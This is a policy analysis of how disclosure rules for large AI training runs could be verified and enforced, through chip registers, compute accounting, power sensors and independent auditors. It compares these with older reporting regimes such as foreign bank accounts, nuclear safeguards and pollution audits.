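Registers would also cover developers that own their hardware. Chip makers could report large sales. Owners of large clusters could report the clusters' locations, as Biden's order briefly required them to do. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so there would be few sellers to watch. American export rules already require some approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year.

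*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how many chips can be traced from public information. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could reduce the 4.5 million untraced chips to about a million. If those were all as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, they could together perform 10^26 operations in about three days. They are almost certainly not all in one place, but their combined computing capacity is large compared with either threshold.

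Satellites can help find unregistered data centres, mainly by detecting their cooling equipment. In one test, a program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100 chips, which would need 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and 292 days to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. Satellites are therefore more useful for enforcing the American states' threshold. Spreading training over many sites makes detection harder.

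Registers also need inspections, and people can deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, in which fake servers with genuine-looking serial numbers replaced equipment that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore turn the machines on as well as read their labels.

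A chip can also help prove its location by answering a signal from a server in a known place, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Nvidia is developing such a system. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. But even a register that listed every chip's location correctly wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

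Employees may know about a training run that their company hasn't declared, and they could report it through a whistleblower channel. Such channels need no new technology, and the AI Office already has one. Baker and colleagues consider the channels' effectiveness uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people knew about an undeclared run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. But employees of one company share incentives and fears, so several may come forward or none may.

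### Compute accounting

Once a regulator knows how many chips a company has, it can ask what they were doing. Compute accounting compares the chips' total capacity with the work that the company has declared and the regulator has verified. It resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant, with chip-hours in place of kilograms:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − explained chip-hours

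Suppose a company has 50,000 H100 chips and accounts for their use over 90 days:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (50,000 chips × 2,160 hours) | 108.0 |
| A declared training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 35.1 |
| Running finished models for customers | 52.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 10.0 |
| Unexplained | 10.9 |

The company has explained 90% of its capacity, which sounds respectable. At 40% utilisation, though, one chip-hour provides about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP, so the remainder could hide

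(10.9 × 10^6) × (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is one and a half times the European threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25, the company would have to leave fewer than 7 million chip-hours, or 6.5% of the total, unexplained. A run of 10^26 would need 70 million chip-hours, far more than the unexplained remainder, so the same accounts rule out a hidden run of that size on these chips during the 90 days.

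The figure for the declared run depends on utilisation, which is hard to verify. If the company claimed to have reached only 30% when it really reached 40%, the run would appear to have used 46.8 million chip-hours, leaving no remainder. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors guard against this by assuming high utilisation. But if they assumed 50%, the run would appear to have used only 28.1 million, and an honest company with slow software would have to explain almost 18 million chip-hours. Inspectors could settle the question by repeating part of the run on the same kind of cluster and timing it.

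Accounting also makes it riskier to understate a declared run. If the company reported the run as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would account for 21 million fewer chip-hours and would have to invent another use for them. Inspectors therefore need to verify the other rows too. The largest of these, customers' use of finished models, contains private data that the company may not want to store or share.

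Two further problems resemble those of nuclear accounting. First, if 5% of capacity went unexplained every quarter, one quarter's unexplained capacity would be too small for a training run of 10^25 operations, but two quarters' would be enough, so inspectors have to add it up across quarters. Second, the method becomes less sensitive as companies grow. Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100 chips, which could supply about 3 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 would take 0.2% of that, and a run of 10^26 about 2%. Probably no company could account for its computing to within 0.2%.

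Companies already log most of what such accounts require, so a regulator with the right to see the logs could begin without new hardware. But companies would still produce the logs themselves, and the accounts would cover only the clusters the regulator knows about.

### Sensors and new chips

Sensors outside the chips could provide evidence that the company doesn't control. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to a single chip's power supply. The monitoring software learned to recognize permitted work, which was running a finished model or idling, and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

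One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if the observed rate held for each of 50,000 chips, inspectors would face about 136,000 alarms a day, so they would need a way to combine them. The test used a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If the recording is contaminated, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure.

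A single meter for the whole building would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They also tested it against eight ways of hiding training. It still detected at least 87% of runs over a day against the most effective disguise, which in small experiments required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. However, they simulated the power data, and other work with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

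Neither sensor measures how many operations a run used. They would be most useful at a site that the company says it uses only for running finished models. At a site where the company trains models all the time, their readings would only show that training is happening, which is already known.

New chips could count operations directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The processors could jointly certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. Nobody has built this yet. Ansari cites an estimate that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. H100 chips already count operations, but their counters are designed for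 finding faults, and the owner may be able to tamper with them. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether chip-based checks between states could work. The optimists expected production within two years, and the pessimists thought it impossible.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of these checks need a person to carry them out, and that person may have reasons not to find anything. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their pollution audited every year and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, in which each plant got a randomly chosen auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central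 fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their own readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Repeat measurements would also be harder to arrange for compute than for smoke, because a second auditor can check a finished training run only if the developer kept good records.

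AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, on terms somewhere between Gujarat's two systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

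Such access can produce unwelcome findings. In October 2026, METR reported that when a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring began, the company was not monitoring some of its training runs for misbehaviour by the models. But the companies chose these evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. The evaluators could check compute only if their agreements gave them access to the cluster records. A right to redact also matters more for compute than for many safety findings, because a company can easily argue that its exact figure is a trade secret. Letting the evaluator give the regulator the unredacted figure would avoid this problem.

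*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends rules borrowed from financial auditing, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors can join companies they have audited, and limits on selling other services to those companies. It notes that many experts own shares in leading AI companies, which leaves few without a conflict. A regulator could copy Gujarat by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on developers, but random assignment achieves little if only three or four firms can do the work.

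### Secrecy and security

Developers object that inspections could expose their most valuable secrets. Anyone who stole a copy of a model's parameters would have nearly everything the training run produced. Baker and colleagues accept that badly designed checks could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that governments may regard the location and size of their data centres as sensitive.

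Inspectors could check a report without seeing the data behind it. Some recent chips support confidential computing, in which both sides approve a program, the chip runs it on encrypted data, and only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the technique is probably not secure against every government. Where a government might break it, the two sides could build and guard a data centre together, but this would be slow and expensive. To limit the concentration of power, Baker and colleagues suggest checking only very large users and requiring several parties to approve any action that would shut chips down.

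The objection that checks would expose confidential information is strongest against repeating the training, because the inspector needs the model, the data and the code. It is much weaker against chip invoices, electricity bills and totals of chip-hours, which show roughly how much computing a company did. Outside suppliers already know much of that. A regulator could ask for these records first and demand access to the model only if the figures are inconsistent.

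## Explanations for unenforced disclosure rules

In several of the older regimes, officials could have compared declarations with another record but seldom did. Scholars of treaties and organisations offer competing explanations for such failures. The ten cases below can test these explanations only roughly, because they are not a random sample and differ in many ways at once.

| Case | Who reports | Who else holds the information | Who checks | Penalty | Cross-border exchange | Outcome |
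|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, eastern and southern Africa | Travellers | Country of departure, if they declared there | Customs, often on paper | Fines, seizure or prosecution | Rare | One conviction per 166 cases |
| Cash, EU | Travellers | Country on the other side of the border | Customs and FIUs | Differs by country | 85 exchanges in three years | Amount of undeclared cash unknown |
| Foreign gifts, US | Universities | Donors | Education Department; nobody before 2019 | Lawsuit; threatened loss of student aid | None | Surge in 2020; completeness unknown |
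| Foreign bank accounts | Owners and, since the 2010s, banks | Banks | Tax authorities | Tax and national penalties | Automatic | About two thirds of the gap closed in Denmark |
| Nuclear material | States without nuclear weapons | Supplier countries | IAEA inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council | Reports go to the IAEA | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme |
| Biological activities | States | Hardly anyone | Nobody | None | Members share reports | 113 of 189 states reported in 2024 |
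| Hiring software, New York City | Employers | Auditors | City department, mainly after complaints | $500 to $1,500 a day | Not relevant | 18 of 391 employers had published an audit |
| AI training runs, US | Developers | Cloud providers, chip makers | No known checks | $10,000 or a year in prison | None | Ended in January 2025 |
| Large AI models, EU | Developers | Cloud providers, chip makers | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No duty on data centres abroad | Number of notifications unpublished |
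| AI safety documents, California | Developers | Staff, outside evaluators | State authorities and the public | $1 million per violation | None | One accusation, no known penalty |

In most of these cases, someone other than the party required to report has a useful record, so a lack of information is rarely the only problem. Only the reform of foreign bank account reporting has produced a large measured improvement. It is also the only case in which a party with little to gain from withholding its records regularly sends them to the authority that needs them.

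### Ambiguity and lack of capacity

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attribute most apparent violations to vague wording, to governments that lack the money or expertise to do what they promised, and to the time that large economic changes take. They treat a general willingness to comply as a useful assumption, conceding that no statistic could prove either it or the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them.

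One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which requires members to report how much of these chemicals they consume each year. Four years after it was signed, only about half of the members had reported fully. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that these countries did not know how to collect the data. The members then worked hard to help them, with some success.

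Chayes and Chayes add that governments usually forgive missing reports as "technical" lapses, because reporting is rarely central to a treaty. The same tolerance would defeat a rule whose main purpose is to obtain information.

They recommend technical help, better ways of settling disputes, and persistent questioning that removes excuses one by one until the only alternative to complying is open defiance. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke a treaty on missile defence. For years the Soviet government said the station tracked objects in space, but under American pressure it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station.

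This explanation fits the reports on biological activities well, since the number of states that had never reported fell sharply after the treaty's support unit began training officials. It does not fit the Danish owners of hidden bank accounts, who knew what they owned and could have declared it on an ordinary tax return. Even so, only 192 of them used a generous amnesty.

AI developers can report their training compute, since they need an estimate of it to plan a training run, but the agencies that check the reports may well lack the capacity to do so. Ambiguity is a more serious problem, because honest developers can disagree about which computation counts. More detailed rules help, but Chayes and Chayes warn that precision also creates loopholes. For instance, the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, so a developer close to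 the threshold might try to stay under it by publishing its synthetic text.

### Rules that ask for little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. Governments can choose easy treaties, and a good record of compliance with those does not show how they would behave under a demanding one. They illustrate this with an imagined school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music.

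Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by how much it changes what states would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and each is tempted to break the agreement while the other keeps it. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs again. Sustaining a 5% reduction requires a punishment that lasts two periods, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the reason for them is more general. As the agreed reduction gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The deterrence condition applies here too, because the cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from cheating.

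Both sides of this debate cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody could easily measure it, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments instead agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water ships pump overboard. The tanks were expensive, but nearly all owners installed them.

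Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Both changes came at the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered more. It suggests that equipment is easier to regulate than what people do with it out of sight. A register of chips, like the rule on tanks, covers equipment, so it may be easier to enforce than a count of training operations, which resembles the old discharge limit.

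Evidence from foreign bank accounts supports the argument that enforcement matters, since owners brought money home only where tax havens strongly enforced the reporting standard. Weak enforcement is a less convincing explanation for why universities ignored the foreign gift rule. They had to file only a short report at most twice a year, yet many failed to do so for decades. In 2020 they filed thousands of reports before the government had claimed the power to cut off student aid. A rule can therefore fail even when it is easy to obey, if nobody reminds people that it exists.

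The argument also applies to the 2024 American survey. Leading AI developers answered it, but they had already promised to share similar information, so their answers are weak evidence of what a developer would do if reporting could delay its next model.

### Rules adopted for appearances

Organisations have many formal procedures that their staff do not follow. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt such procedures because governments, professions and the public expect them to. Having the procedure brings legitimacy and money, whether or not it improves the work. If managers enforced it strictly, it would get in the way of the work or turn out to be useless, so they separate it from daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling".

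A decoupled organisation keeps its goals vague and avoids collecting data on its results. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and tries to ignore how many it cures. Inspections become ceremonial. Accreditation bodies and government agencies cooperate, because they also find it easier to accept a certificate than to check the work it covers. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Staff often act in good faith and solve problems informally, and the arrangement may even work well in the long run.

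FATF's ratings largely fit this theory, since most countries have similar laws but very different results. The theory may also explain why so many authorities do not know how well they are doing. The European Commission judged its cash rules largely by asking customs services to rate their own work, and New York City's department examined only employers that had already published an audit.

The IAEA's behaviour only partly fits the explanation that regulators avoid findings that would expose their own failures. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the agency sought new powers to look for undeclared sites, although finding more of them would have drawn attention to its earlier failures. However, Lyman suspects that the IAEA dropped an accounting formula to hide poor results, which would fit the explanation.

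Decoupling is hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity, because both leave a good law rarely put into practice. How governments respond to offers of help can distinguish the two. Many governments that had never reported on biology began to do so after receiving training, which points to a lack of capacity. New York City's department seldom asked for the help available from the city's technology office, which looks more like decoupling.

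California's law makes decoupling easy, because developers write the safety frameworks that they must follow. A company can publish an impressive framework without changing how its engineers work. The risk with confidential compute reports is instead that officials may count them as a success without comparing them with anything.

### Who wants enforcement and who pays for it

Enforcement heavily burdens a few organisations, while its benefits are spread thinly across everyone else. A university under investigation hires lawyers and calls its representatives in Congress, while few voters know that the rule exists. Politicians may therefore prefer a strict law with weak enforcement, and may set low fines on purpose. Downs and colleagues describe this in trade policy, where leaders set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when an important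 industry demands protection.

Chayes and Chayes agree that governments decide politically how much enforcement they want. A 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that an international institution is likely to change behaviour only if the supporters of compliance are strong enough to defeat those who benefit from the status quo, but not so strong that they would have won without the institution. The post leaves open how often this is the case.

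The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from the disclosure rule for foreign gifts to American universities. Investigations began in 2019, stopped under the next president and resumed under the one after, though the statute did not change. Reporting of AI training runs also ended under a new president. California's legislature cut the maximum fine in its AI law by 90% before passing it.

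Reporting of foreign bank accounts is again the exception. Banks and very rich families failed to stop it, although they are as concentrated and well connected as any interest group. The financial crisis had made governments short of money and banks unpopular, and the United States could threaten foreign banks' income. Once the exchange of data was running, it also continued through many changes of government. Politics doesn't explain every failure at African borders either, since no interest group is known to have lobbied to keep paper forms.

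### Comparing the fines with the cost of training

A developer has reason to report if the expected penalty for not reporting is larger than what it gains by staying silent. The cost of a training run gives a sense of the amounts involved. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. By then, the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

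A training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million on chips as fast as an H100. This assumes, as Denain and Wu (2026) do in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main stage of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. They chose the speed range for chips with slower connections, so a developer with faster connections would probably pay near the lower end.

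The table uses $300 million as a round figure and, for simplicity, counts a euro as a dollar.

| Law and developer | Maximum fine | Share of a $300 million run |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.3% |
| New York State, later violation | $3 million | 1% |
| EU, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | 5% |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 200% |

Neither California nor New York State requires notice of a training run, so their fines are for breaking other duties, such as the duty to publish a safety framework. These fines are tiny for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is $1 million every 13 minutes. A fine fixed in dollars also deters less as training becomes more expensive. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs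 to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

However, a developer that stays silent avoids only what a report might set off, not the cost of the run, which it pays either way. Suppose a developer fears that officials' questions will delay a run on 100,000 chips by a week. At $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost about $34 million. A fine of $1 million could not outweigh that even if officials were certain to catch the developer, and neither could the €15 million that a start-up with little revenue risks in the EU. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 6% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to outweigh the cost of the delay.

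No current law makes a developer wait for permission to train, so the real gain from not reporting may be much smaller. If reporting costs $150,000 in staff time, a 20% chance of a $1 million fine outweighs it, because the expected fine is $200,000. Whether a fine is large enough therefore depends mostly on what officials do with a report. If they begin to delay or restrict models, developers will have much more reason to hide them, and fines will have to rise.

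The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, which could cost a large developer far more than the fine, just as detaining tankers cost their owners far more than fines did. But such a power only works if officials are willing to use it, and no university has yet lost its student aid for failing to disclose foreign gifts.

### How AI differs from the older cases

A reporting rule for AI training compute would apply to far fewer people or companies than any of the domestic regimes. Officials can contact every company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, whereas customs officers could never contact every traveller. Officials would lose this advantage if the threshold were much lower. Epoch AI warns that at a threshold of 10^23, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projection. Having few companies to regulate also makes opposition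 more likely to be organised, because a handful of rich companies can coordinate against a rule more easily than thousands of travellers or employers can.

The size and cost of the equipment clearly make AI computing easier to monitor. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate, so building one produces many contracts and invoices. Outsiders can study such sites even in a rival country. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. No comparable method exists for biological work, which fits into an ordinary laboratory.

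Definitions that keep changing make AI harder to regulate. Customs officers can apply the same €10,000 threshold for years, but a compute threshold can lose its meaning when developers change their methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, and a regulator would count only some of it.

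Treaty negotiators often deal with this problem by putting technical rules in an annex that members can change by vote, as Chayes and Chayes describe. An AI regulator with the power to update its counting rules would likewise not have to wait for a new law. It would have to use that power often, and each change would give developers another chance to lobby.

Secrecy also makes disclosure rules harder to enforce. The most capable models are now among the least transparent, according to a summary of the Stanford report by the research site MediaWell. Developers can still report confidentially, but then outsiders cannot check the reports for what officials miss, the way the Midas Project checked OpenAI's documents in California.

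Disclosure rules are hardest to enforce against developers in rival states. An American or European inspector cannot enter a Chinese data centre without China's consent, which China has little reason to give unless it gets similar access in return. This also weakens support for rules at home, because developers can argue that reporting slows them down while their foreign competitors face no such delay. That argument has some force against a rule that delays training, but very little against one that only requires developers to file a confidential form.

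Chinese companies do disclose information about their computing when they want something in return. MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock market in January 2026 to raise money from investors, and they revealed their spending on research compute in the documents they had to file. Denain and Wu built their estimates on those figures.
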